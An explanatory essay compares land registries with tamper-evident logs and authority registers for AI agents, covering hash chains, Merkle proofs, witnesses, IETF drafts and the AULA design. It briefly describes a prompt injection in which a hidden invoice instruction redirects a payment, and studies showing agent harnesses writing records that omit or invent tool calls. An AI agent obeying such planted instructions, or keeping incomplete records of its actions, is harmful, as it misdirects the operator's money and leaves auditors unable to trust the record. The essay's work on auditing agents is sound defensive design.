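# Land Registries as Models for Tamper-Evident Records of AI Agent Actions

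## What land registries and agent logs record

A land registry is a public office that keeps records of rights in land, such as ownership, mortgages, leases and rights of way. Buyers and lenders consult the records before they buy or lend, and courts consult them when two people claim the same plot. Scotland opened a national register of deeds in 1617, and Ireland followed in 1708.

The log of an AI agent is a much newer kind of record. An AI agent takes actions, such as sending emails or paying invoices, without a person approving each one, and its log records what it did. People consult these logs for much the same reason they consult land records, which is to learn about events that affect money or rights and that they did not witness. Many designers want agent logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes to the record, though nothing prevents them. Land registries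 have centuries of experience with forged papers, rival claims and clerks' mistakes, so they are a natural place to look for ideas. The comparison is only an analogy, since land statutes do not govern software logs.

### Deeds, recording and registration of title

Before there were public registries, English landowners proved ownership with bundles of deeds. A deed is a signed document that transfers an interest in land or charges it (makes it security for a debt). At a sale, the buyer's lawyer worked backwards from the deed by which the seller had bought the land, in principle as far as the first grant from the Crown. Lawyers call this series of past transfers the chain of title. A defect in one transfer undermines every later one, under the rule *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody can give what they do not have). Checking the chain was slow, and the next buyer's lawyer had to repeat it. A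 dishonest seller could also leave an inconvenient deed out of the bundle, and the remaining papers might not reveal the gap.

A recording system moves the evidence into a public office. The office files deeds in order and does not rule on who owns the land. Ireland's Registry of Deeds shows how little such an office needs to do. Its staff stamped and filed a signed summary of each deed, called a memorial, and did not keep the deed itself. They guaranteed nobody's title. What they did keep was the order in which the papers arrived, and this mattered because a registered deed took precedence over an unregistered one. Buyers in a recording system still have to read the chain and judge it for themselves, although the law can shorten the job: in Hong Kong a seller generally has to prove title only for the fifteen years before the sale. Most of the United States works this way. So do France, South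 Africa and the Netherlands, as Moss and Beck (2022), two specialists at Britain's mapping agency, point out in *What is the issue with land registration?*

Under title registration, the state's register itself determines who owns the land. The best-known form is the Torrens system, named after Robert Richard Torrens, a former customs official. He took the Real Property Act through the parliament of South Australia against stiff opposition from lawyers, and it came into force on 2 July 1858. Torrens adapted the system from the British register of merchant ships, in which a seller surrendered a certificate to the registrar and the buyer received a new one. The registrar examined a land transfer once and then changed the entry, and that change made the buyer the owner. Later buyers could read the current entry without examining the old deeds. Under the rule of indefeasibility, a registered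 title stands even if the transaction behind it was defective, subject to listed exceptions. The state compensates people who lose their land through fraud or a registrar's mistake.

Moss and Beck write that deeds "show the working but leave the reader to interpret the results". A title register gives the results without the working, and those results are incomplete because some rights bind an owner without appearing on the register. Title registration has not simply replaced deeds registration. Scotland kept a deeds register for nearly 400 years, introduced a title register, and 33 years later moved to a hybrid of the two.

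Deed recording and title registration can treat a forged deed differently. Suppose Ann owns a house, and Ben forges Ann's signature on a deed transferring it to Cara, takes Cara's money and disappears. Cara doesn't know about the forgery, and neither does Dev, who lends Cara part of the price and takes a mortgage on the house. A recording office would file both documents, but a forged deed transfers nothing, so Ann would still own the house, Cara would have lost the money and Dev would hold a mortgage on a house Cara never owned. In a title registration system, Cara's name goes on the register. Depending on local rules, Cara may then keep the house, and Ann may receive only compensation.

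### Provenance, priority and conclusiveness

Ann's case turns on three properties of a land record, and it helps to keep them apart.

Provenance is where a right came from. Ann can show the deed by which she bought the house and the deeds before it, whereas Cara has only a forgery.

Priority is the rule that decides which of two conflicting claims prevails. Suppose Cara borrows again on the same house from a second lender. If the house later sells for less than the two debts combined, priority determines whether Dev or the second lender gets paid first. The answer often depends on dates, but the law has to choose which dates count. Under the Irish rule, a buyer who signed first but never registered could lose to one who signed later and registered.

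A record is conclusive when a reader may rely on it without checking further. Records in a recording system are never quite conclusive, because an old defect can always surface. In a title registration system, an entry is conclusive as soon as the registrar makes it, because a statute gives it that effect.

A record can have some of these properties without others. The Irish registry, for example, offered good evidence of the order of deeds but no assurance that any of them was valid.

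### What an agent does and what its log holds

The vocabulary of AI agents is unsettled. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, opens with a researcher's complaint that nobody at a recent conference explained "harness" in the same way. The basic division of labour is clear enough, though. The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay an invoice itself, but it can produce a structured request to use a tool, known as a tool call. Other software, called the harness, then carries out the request. According to *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the harness also writes the record of the run.

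*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry of AI systems, counts drones, robots and copies that an agent makes of itself as agents, so long as they select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. A more ordinary example is a firm that uses an agent to handle its purchasing. The finance manager has issued a grant, a recorded permission that allows the agent to pay approved suppliers up to £50,000 per invoice. The grant is held in a system the agent does not control. When an invoice for £40,000 arrives, the model reads it and requests the payment tool, supplying the payee, the account number and the amount. The harness sends the request to the bank, passes the bank's confirmation back to the model and writes an entry in the log. The firm is the operator, meaning that it runs the agent and answers for it.

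What would that entry contain? The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that the software making the calls log them for audit purposes. For the contents, a useful guide is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from an open-source project that sets shared formats for monitoring software. A span is a timed record of one operation. Applied to the payment, with invented values, the main fields for a tool call look like this:

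| Field | Value for the £40,000 payment | Status in the format |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | Required |
| Tool name | pay_invoice | Recommended |
| Call identifier | call_7f3a | Recommended if available |
| Error type | none, as the call succeeded | Required only after an error |
| Arguments | payee, account number, £40,000 | Opt-in |
| Result | bank's confirmation and reference | Opt-in |

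The last two rows are off by default. Unless the firm switches them on, the log will record that a payment tool ran without error, but not how much money left or where it went. This default is sensible because such content is often sensitive and storing it costs money. For model inputs and outputs, OpenTelemetry suggests that firms with those concerns keep the content in separate storage and put a reference in the log. The Irish registry's memorials worked similarly, with a summary in the public file and the full document elsewhere. In both cases, the entry is of limited use if the original goes missing.

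OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a broader list of fields, includes identifiers for the agent and the conversation but has no field for the grant under which the agent acted.

### The same questions about a payment

The payment's provenance is the chain of authority behind it. A full account would trace the bank transfer back to the tool call, the grant, the finance manager, and the source of the manager's power over the firm's money. Existing systems trace only part of this chain. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority or who is legally responsible for the agent. The bank's acceptance of the agent's credentials therefore proves little about whether the authority was valid, much as a working key to Ann's front door proves little about who owns the house.

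Priority matters when two conflicting events happen at nearly the same time. For example, the finance manager might withdraw the grant in the same minute as the agent pays. A land registry can order such events more easily because the papers all arrive at one office, while the withdrawal and the payment may be recorded in different systems, each with its own clock.

Conclusiveness, meaning that an auditor, a bank or a court can treat the record as settling the matter, is the hardest of the three to carry over. Statute determines when a registered title is conclusive. For AI logs, lawmakers have so far been more concerned with ensuring that the logs exist. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. A duty to keep a record does not make it conclusive, and there are practical reasons to hesitate before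 treating it that way. Dai and colleagues tested an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Most harnesses in the study did better. Of 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and a reader could not have detected the problem from any of those records alone.

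### Hashes and signatures

Almost every design for a tamper-evident log uses two cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. According to the hash standard published by NIST, the US standards agency, any change to a message will, with very high probability, produce a different digest. Finding two messages with the same digest is also computationally infeasible, so a cheat cannot prepare a false entry with the same digest as a true one.

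Suppose the firm computes the digest of its payment entry on Monday and sends it to an auditor. On Friday the auditor asks for the entry and computes the digest again. If someone has changed £40,000 to £14,000, the digests will differ, and the auditor will know the entry was changed without having seen the original. The check fails if an employee can rewrite both the entry and the only copy of its digest. Designers often link entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the digest of the one before, so the auditor only needs to keep the latest digest.

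A signer computes a digital signature from a document using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists the purposes as detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party. Ben can copy Ann's handwritten signature because it looks much the same on every deed. Her digital signature depends on the text, so he cannot move it from one deed to another. He would have to steal her private key or trick her into using it, and the resulting signature would then be valid.

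These tools protect integrity, the property that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. They do not ensure completeness, the property that every relevant event was recorded, or that the entries are true. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record and then making it write falsely. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the hash chain verified on all 28.

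### Forgery and clerical error

A record can be wrong in two ways. In a forgery, the authority behind the record is false. Ben's deed is the standard example, because Ann never consented to it, even if the clerk copies it into the register letter for letter. In a clerical error, the instruction is true but somebody enters it wrongly. An example would be if Ann sold her house at number 12 to Cara, with no Ben involved, and the clerk typed number 21.

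Fraud and recording errors can both affect the purchasing agent. A thief with the finance manager's password might issue a grant that adds a sham supplier to the approved list. The agent then pays the sham supplier £40,000, and every line of the log is accurate. Alternatively, the grant and the invoice might be genuine and the bank might pay £40,000, but a fault in the harness causes the log to show £4,000.

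Different checks catch these failures. Comparing the entry with the document behind it will expose the typing mistake but not the forgery. Asking Ann whether she sold her house will expose the forgery but may miss the typing mistake, because she did sell a house and may well say yes. Hashing will catch neither if the error occurred before anyone computed the digest.

Agents also face a kind of false authority with no close counterpart in a deeds office. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* lists prompt injection among the risks of the harness, in which untrusted content enters the agent's working context and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden instruction to use a different bank account. The grant is real, and nobody has copied a signature or stolen a password. But nobody with authority over the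 firm's money chose that account, so the case is closer to Ben's deed than to the clerk's slip.

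## The case for storing every entry and judging it later

One way to deal with false or mistaken entries is to record them anyway. On this view, an agent log should work like a recording office, which accepts each document in order, never alters it, and lets later readers decide its legal effect.

American recording offices come close to this. California's *Government Code section 27201* requires a county recorder to accept any document of an authorised kind that meets the formal requirements and contains enough information for the index. The recorder may not refuse it for "lack of legal sufficiency", a ban that the legislature introduced in 1982, according to the California Attorney General. The recorder marks each document with the hour and minute of its arrival, as *Government Code section 27320* requires, and files it. San Mateo County's *Recording Requirements* warns the public that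 staff do not examine documents for correctness. A clerk who files Ben's forged deed has therefore done the job properly if the paperwork is in order.

### How a title search works

A buyer can't read every document in the county, so the office also needs an index. In *What's in the Pockets?* (2024), Denver property lawyers Anderson, Notarianni and McMahon describe the usual arrangement from their practice. Colorado's county clerks keep documents in chronological order and index them by the names of the grantor, who gives an interest in the property, and the grantee, who receives it.

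Suppose Ann's house is in such a county and Cara wants to buy it. Cara first looks up Ann in the grantee index and finds a 2009 deed from Tom. She then looks up Tom in the same index, finds the 1988 deed that gave him the house, and continues back to the original source of title. Next she looks up each of these owners in the grantor index for the years they owned the house, to see whether Tom sold or mortgaged it to anyone else before he sold it to Ann, and whether Ann has done so since. Finally, she has to read the documents themselves because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, a later deed rarely repeats the rights of way or mineral rights that earlier deeds created.

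This method can miss recorded deeds, because the searcher gets each name from a document already found. Suppose Tom had first sold the house to Eve, who never recorded her deed, and Eve then sold it to Fay, who did record hers. Fay's deed is filed under Eve and Fay, and Cara has no reason to look up either name. The legal guide *1.10 Recorder's Office* acknowledges that this kind of search will not find such deeds, which lawyers call wild deeds. According to the dictionary definition in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild Deeds* (2019), a post on a law professors' blog, a wild deed can result from an indexing mistake as well as from a missing document.

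The leading example is *Sabo v. Horvath* (1976), an Alaska case in which Grover Lowery conveyed the same five acres twice. The Horvaths bought before Lowery received his patent, the document by which the government first grants land to a private owner, and recorded their deed in January 1970. The Sabos bought after the patent and recorded in December 1973. A search forward from the patent would have missed the Horvaths' deed because it was older than the patent. The Alaska Supreme Court held that a deed recorded outside the chain of title gives no constructive notice, meaning that the law does not treat later buyers as if they knew about it. The court therefore ruled for the Sabos, although they had recorded almost four years later. An index arranged by plot would have shown both deeds together, but Reppy (2010) explains that Alaska has always indexed conveyances by name.

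The Horvaths' deed had been in the public file all along, and nobody had altered it. Agent logs can fail in the same way.

### Chaining the entries

A recording office protects its files with locked rooms and date stamps. Software can protect the order of a log with a hash chain. The rule for building one is short:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, entry i is the new entry, and h(i−1) is the previous digest. The chain starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the purchasing firm's log records the invoice's arrival, the agent's payment request, and the bank's confirmation, in that order. The software hashes the starting value together with the invoice entry to get h(1), then h(1) with the payment request to get h(2), and h(2) with the confirmation to get h(3). The last digest therefore depends on all three entries and their order. If an employee later edits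 the payment request, recomputing the chain gives different values for h(2) and h(3).

Detecting tampering depends mostly on the auditor's copy. An employee who controls the whole log can edit an old entry and recompute every digest after it, which takes a computer very little time. The new chain will be consistent, so only a person who holds one of the old digests can detect the change.

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed time-stamping documents by linking digests, so that even the time-stamping service could not easily backdate one. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied hash chains to audit logs on computers that an attacker might later take over. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how a tree of hashes could make a log much quicker to check.

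### Trees, checkpoints and witnesses

A plain chain is slow to check because matching an old entry to the latest digest requires working through every link in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight digests in pairs to get four, the four to get two, and the two to get a single digest called the root.

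To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of three digests: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each digest in turn, and should arrive at the root. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With the common SHA-256 hash function, 20 digests take up 640 bytes. The auditor also learns nothing about the contents of the other entries, which matters if they concern other suppliers.

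A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose the auditor saw the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the digest covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the old root together with that digest and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes can need a few more digests, but the proof grows only with the number of times the log has doubled in size.

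These proofs are useful only if the auditor has a root that the operator can't later disown. The usual solution is a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root at a given moment. The firm could still cheat by keeping two logs, showing its auditor one with a payment of £40,000 and its insurer another with a payment of £4,000. Both logs would pass every test described so far. The auditor and the insurer would discover the trick only by comparing checkpoints, which would give them two conflicting statements signed by the firm.

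Witnesses make that comparison routine. *The Agent Record* (2026), a specification from the 1F916 Protocol Project, describes how a witness works. In the existing deployment, the registry that keeps the logs issues a checkpoint every five minutes. An independent witness fetches the latest checkpoint, checks its signature, and requests a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw. If the signature and proof are valid, the witness adds its own signature and publishes it somewhere the registry cannot write. The design borrows from Certificate Transparency, a 2013 scheme for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

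Outside reviewers found two places where the project's checking program verified a signature with a key taken from the file it was checking. A forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key and included that key in the file. The project's own audit then found that the program would accept forged proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries, because of how it divided large numbers. The underlying mathematics was sound in both cases, which suggests that such systems are likely to break in their software.

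The current draft addresses this by requiring a checker to return one of four verdicts. "Witnessed" means that an independent witness, whose key the reader already had, compared the checkpoint with an earlier one and countersigned it. "Consistent-unwitnessed" means that the proofs hold under a registry key the reader already had, but no such witness has confirmed them. "Unanchored" means that every key came from the file itself, so the proofs show only that the file is internally consistent. "Diverged" means that a check failed.

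### Three drafts for agent logs

Several people have proposed turning these tools into a common format for agent logs. They submitted their proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can post a draft there, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it. *The Agent Record* and the two drafts below are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

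Some of them build on a general framework that the IETF has adopted, which came out of its *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT)* working group. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that registers signed statements. In late November 2026 the group's page listed 39 related documents outside its own programme, many of them competing formats for agent records. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had proposed a session in May towards forming a separate group on auditing agents.

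*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies twelve mandatory fields for each record. They identify the record, the agent, its software version and the session; give the time and the action's type, details and outcome; and include the previous record's digest. Software can write the same record in different ways, for instance with the fields in another order, and each version would have a different digest, so the paper prescribes a single standard form for hashing. For privacy, it bars raw inputs and outputs and requires their digests instead. The payment's amount and payee would therefore not appear in the record, and a reader would need a separate copy of the invoice to learn anything from the digests.

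Sharif's most useful addition is that each record has to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every payment needs a record of the decision to allow it, written in advance, and a second record of what happened. A log written only afterwards might show that a check took place without showing that the check could have stopped anything.

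*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) separates the operator from the keeper of the log. In the April 2026 version (a revision followed in October), the operator signs a record of each "material action", such as a payment or a contract, and sends it to an independent custodian. The custodian checks that the signature matches a registered key, that the required fields are present, that the record follows directly from the one before, and that the operator submitted it within 300 seconds of capturing it. Only a record that passes every check goes into the log, and the operator then gets a signed receipt.

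Emirdag states that admission does not assess the "correctness, legality, or commercial merit" of the action. The draft doesn't mention land registries, but the custodian's role is much like that of the California recorder, who checks the form of a deed but not its validity.

| | Sharif | Emirdag | *The Agent Record* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | The agent or a separate recorder | An independent custodian | A registry that readers need not trust |
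| What links the entries | Digest of the previous record | Digest of the content, previous link, time and agent's name | Hash chain and Merkle tree |
| Evidence of authority | Optional reference to a policy | Optional permissions and delegation credentials | Who holds each signing key |
| Outside check | Optional third-party timestamp | Custodian's receipt | Witnesses' countersignatures |

A supporter of the recording approach would accept that the third row offers little. The log preserves whatever evidence of authority the operator supplied, and a later reader decides whether it was enough. At Emirdag's minimum level of identification, the custodian will admit a payment with no evidence of authority.

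The fourth row matters more to this approach, because a log that its keeper can rewrite is of little use to someone judging it later. Emirdag concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate records. Witnesses reduce that risk, though *The Agent Record* has had little outside use. Its developers run it for more than 600 agents, but when they published the draft in August 2026, nobody else had built a checker from the text alone.

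Sharif also allows one exception to the rule against altering entries. When privacy law requires a deletion, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's digest, so a checker can accept the break in the chain. A later reader can see that a record existed and why it was deleted, but can no longer judge it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) provides the best measurements of such a log's overhead, using a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. The prototype sits between the agent and its tools and records eight fields for each action. For the £40,000 payment, the entry would hold the call the model proposed, the rule that permitted it, any human approval, the request sent to the bank, and the bank's reply. The remaining fields identify the material the agent had read, the software versions, and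 any other agent that had delegated the task. If a hidden instruction in an invoice had changed the bank account, an investigator could trace the payment back to that invoice.

The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches, typically of 100, with a Merkle tree for each. It links the batches by computing R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)), where M(t) is the root of batch t, and posts R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent parties copy. The entries stay on the operator's systems when R(t) is posted, but anyone who later receives an entry and its proof can check it against the public value.

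To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions and counted how often the checker noticed:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With public posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
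| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed two changes, both to the final entry, which has no successor to expose a change, and it raised no false alarms. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test is better evidence that the code works than that the design would survive a determined attacker. The paper adopts Schneier and Kelsey's limit that once an attacker controls the machine, nobody can trust the entries it writes from then on. It also does not claim to capture actions that bypass the recorder.

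The time and storage measurements are more informative. Recording an event took 512 bytes and a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for plain text logging. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch, but that is still short compared with a typical call to an outside service. The workload was synthetic except for 38 events from real runs of SWE-agent, the programming harness from the previous section, and the added time in those runs was even smaller.

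Posting the digests for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of the most recent log unprotected. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

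Many firms would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with an ordinary transparency log or timestamp service. They argue for public posting only for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on an auditor, and they did not measure the alternatives.

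### Why not examine entries at the door?

The most obvious reason to store every entry and judge it later is speed. At one event per second, an agent produces 100,000 entries in about 28 hours. A registrar who spent a minute on each would need 69 days of nonstop work. At 512 bytes each, the entries take up only about 51 megabytes, so storing them selectively would save little space.

Software could do the examining instead, but refusing an entry does more damage in an agent log than in a title register. If a registrar rejects a bad deed, the transfer fails and the owner is protected. By the time a log receives the record of a completed payment, the money has gone. Rejecting the record because the payee was a sham supplier would destroy evidence of the fraud and leave the fraud itself untouched. A wrongly accepted entry does less harm, because a later reader can still disregard it. (Blocking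 the payment beforehand is a sensible thing to do, but that is the job of the payment system, and the log should record the refusal.)

The law on agents' authority is also unsettled. A gatekeeper would have to use today's best guess about which grants are valid. If every entry is stored, a court can apply a better rule later.

Colorado's experience lends some support to storing every entry and judging it later. The state once offered a Torrens register alongside its recording system, but adding a property to the register required something close to a lawsuit to establish every interest in the land. Anderson and colleagues report that the scheme was never very popular and that the legislature essentially repealed it in 2018. Two of them sit on the committee that drafts Colorado's standards for title searches, so they are not neutral, and the failure of an optional scheme in one state is weak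 evidence about systems that start with universal registration.

### The cost of repeating the search

The main objection is that a recording system saves the office work by passing it on to readers, who must each repeat the search and may disagree. In the Colorado case *Moeller v. Ferrari Energy*, a deed reserved half the mineral rights to the sellers, but an earlier deed had already reserved half. Anderson and colleagues criticise the court of appeals for refusing to consider the earlier deed until it had found the later one ambiguous. The state bar association responded in 2021 with a standard that calls for reviewing the whole chain every time.

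Computers do much of this work. An auditor who verified the log up to Monday's checkpoint can resume from there on Friday by checking one consistency proof and the entries added since. Well-labelled fields also make the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They warn that part of the gain comes from the search software.

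Computerized records can still have the wild deed problem. Suppose the purchasing agent splits its work into two parallel runs. Sharif's format gives each run its own session and requires the parent's log to name the new session. If the harness leaves that name out, the second run's log will pass every integrity check, but an auditor who starts from the parent won't find it. Agent Flight Recorder links in the opposite direction, from a delegated task back to the request that started it. A log needs both links for the same reason that a county needs an index of grantors and an index of grantees. Without both, the auditor can scan every entry from every agent, which is practical for a computer with access to all the logs. An inclusion proof can't replace this search because it shows that a given entry is present, not that the auditor has found all the relevant ones.

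This leaves the legal judgement, which a person may have to make afresh each time. That matters less when few entries need judging. Every house sale calls for a title search, but most log entries will never be disputed, and a firm that argues over five payments in 100,000 is better off paying for five investigations than for 100,000 examinations. Judging entries later suits people less well when they must decide before they act. A supplier who receives a large order from an agent wants to know that afternoon whether the agent had authority to place it, and a recording system can offer only the documents needed to work that out.

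## The case for a register that decides who had authority

On another view, the supplier should be able to consult one official register to learn whether the agent has authority. Suppose the firm extends the purchasing agent's grant to cover orders as well as payments, with the same £50,000 limit, and the agent orders £40,000 of steel. The supplier should be able to check the register and rely on the answer without reading the firm's logs or investigating who signed what.

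Banks have a similar need. Blycha and colleagues report that some have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. They quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who attributed this to a lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, finding out what the customer authorised, and deciding who is liable.

Examining every action in advance would be far too slow, but grants are much rarer than actions. The firm's agent might pay 10,000 invoices under one grant. A registrar who spent an eight-hour day examining that grant would average about three seconds per invoice.

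### How title registration works

When land in England and Wales is first registered under the Land Registration Act 2002, the applicant submits the deeds and the registrar examines them. Under section 9, to grant absolute title, the best class, the registrar must think that a competent adviser could properly tell a willing buyer to accept the title. The registrar may overlook a defect that seems unlikely to disturb the owner. An applicant who has lost the deeds may get only a possessory title, which leaves older claims alive, though the registrar can upgrade it after twelve years.

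In 1957 Theodore Ruoff, who later became Chief Land Registrar, summed up the Torrens system in three principles. Under the mirror principle, the register should show every fact that matters to the title. Under the curtain principle, a buyer need not look behind the register. For instance, if Ann holds her house in trust for herself and her brother, the register does not set out the trust. At most it carries a restriction that in practice makes the buyer pay two trustees. Under the insurance principle, the state compensates people who suffer a loss because of a mistake in the register.

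Under section 58, if the registrar enters Cara as the owner of a legal estate that would not otherwise be hers, the Act treats it as hers because of the entry. This holds even if a forger signed the transfer, although a later correction may undo it. The rule does not apply while another required entry is missing, such as the note of a new lease on the landlord's title. A log entry has no such effect on what it records. Deleting the record of a £40,000 payment, for example, does not bring the money back.

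The law deliberately lets some interests bind a buyer even though the register does not show them. Schedule 3 of the Act lists these interests, which include most leases of seven years or less, many rights of way, and the interests of people in actual occupation. In *Williams & Glyn's Bank v Boland* (1980), decided under an earlier Act, a husband was the sole registered owner of a house that his wife had helped to buy. He mortgaged it to a bank, which did not ask her about her rights, and the House of Lords held that her share bound the bank because she lived there. Under the 2002 Act, a buyer escapes an occupier's interest only if the buyer did not know of it and a reasonably careful inspection would not have revealed the occupation. English buyers therefore still need to inspect the house as well as the register.

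A register of agents would have gaps too. The firm might become insolvent, or a court might freeze its accounts, before anyone updated the agent's entry.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues explicitly draw on Torrens land registers, company registers and registers of security interests for their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They want a registrar independent of every company that builds or runs agents. The register could be a conventional database with signed entries and does not need a blockchain.

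To use it, the firm first registers its agent. A cryptographic commitment ties the entry to the agent's software, so other programs can check that the system acting is the one the firm registered. Every entry must also be traceable to an identified person or company that is accountable for the agent. The firm then signs a mandate, a grant of authority written in both ordinary language and code. It sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask a person, and how the firm can shut it down.

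Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock compares the proposed action with the mandate. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to the system that holds the firm's live legal records. It would allow the £40,000 order, but would normally escalate an order for £60,000 to the finance manager.

The agent also shows the supplier a signed credential, and the supplier's software checks it against the register or a stored copy. The software confirms that the agent has an entry, the mandate matches the version the firm signed, the credential is in date, the order falls within its limits, and nobody has recorded a revocation. In a sample exchange printed with the paper, an agent with a limit of A$50,000 proposes a A$12,000 purchase, and the reply is "verified", with each check marked true.

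AULA keeps its record of authority apart from its record of acts. The public register lists only registrations, changes of ownership, amendments to an agent's authorisation, and revocations, along with cryptographic seals that let a reader check an unpublished mandate. It contains no names, prices or contract text. A private system, called the control plane, holds the mandates themselves and an entry for each governed action, with the clause applied, the result, the time and a digest of the data exchanged. The steel order would appear only there. Blycha and colleagues separate the two to protect commercial secrets, but the separation also keeps the register small. The firm still needs a trustworthy log, because the public register contains no evidence of what the agent did with its authority.

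AULA's register examines entries less thoroughly beforehand than England's land registry does. New entries come from the control plane, which a firm may run itself. The registrar identifies the person behind each entry and rejects anyone whose earlier agents have had their registration revoked. The paper does not describe anyone checking whether the finance manager had the power to sign the mandate. If the manager lacked that power, the supplier's check could still return "verified".

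AULA also has no equivalent of section 58. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that existing digital identity laws do not cover agents, so until a legislature extends them, registration would have to use an accredited or private register. A supplier who relied on such a register would have good evidence of authority but no statutory guarantee.

### Delegation and revocation

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Under AULA, a credential can only narrow as it passes down the line. If A₀ is the set of acts the firm permits, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets that successive agents receive, then

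A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

An agent with a £50,000 limit can give a sub-agent a £5,000 limit for stationery. The sub-agent cannot raise that limit to £10,000 or use it to buy steel. The rule is close to *nemo dat* (no one can give what they do not have), but the supplier's software can check every link in the chain of delegation in seconds.

Unless the mandate also sets an overall limit, ten sub-agents with credentials limited to £50,000 each could order £500,000 of steel between them. AULA would compare records across many agents to find steps that each comply with the rules but together break them, but generally only after the orders have gone out.

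When the firm withdraws an agent's authority, the control plane notifies the agent's interlock, and every credential derived from the agent's credential becomes invalid. The notice then goes to the interlocks of the companies that deal with the agent. The public register records the change afterwards, so it may be the last place to show it, which would be a serious fault in a land register.

AULA limits the damage with expiry dates. A supplier who missed the revocation notice must stop relying on the credential when it expires, so the validity period is the longest the supplier could be exposed. The credential in the sample exchange expires in almost 16 weeks. If nothing else limited its validity, a supplier cut off from updates could keep accepting orders from a revoked agent until then. Shorter validity would reduce the risk but require more frequent renewal.

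Even if a firm promptly revokes an agent's authority, it may still be bound by what the agent does afterwards. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had let a trader believe that his wife could buy on his credit. His insanity later ended her authority, but she kept ordering goods. The court made him pay because the trader had not known he was insane. A firm that has presented an agent as authorised can stay bound in the same way. Blycha and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to treat a recorded revocation as notice. Binding outsiders to the register would take legislation.

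### Other plans for agent registers

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would put more on the public record. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. It is meant to provide both thin identity, which ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it, and thick identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another so that the law can penalise the right one. They expect A-corps to achieve thick identity because the AI systems running one would have reason to share control of its money only with systems that have the same goals. That prediction is much more speculative than the registry, which could work even if the prediction is wrong.

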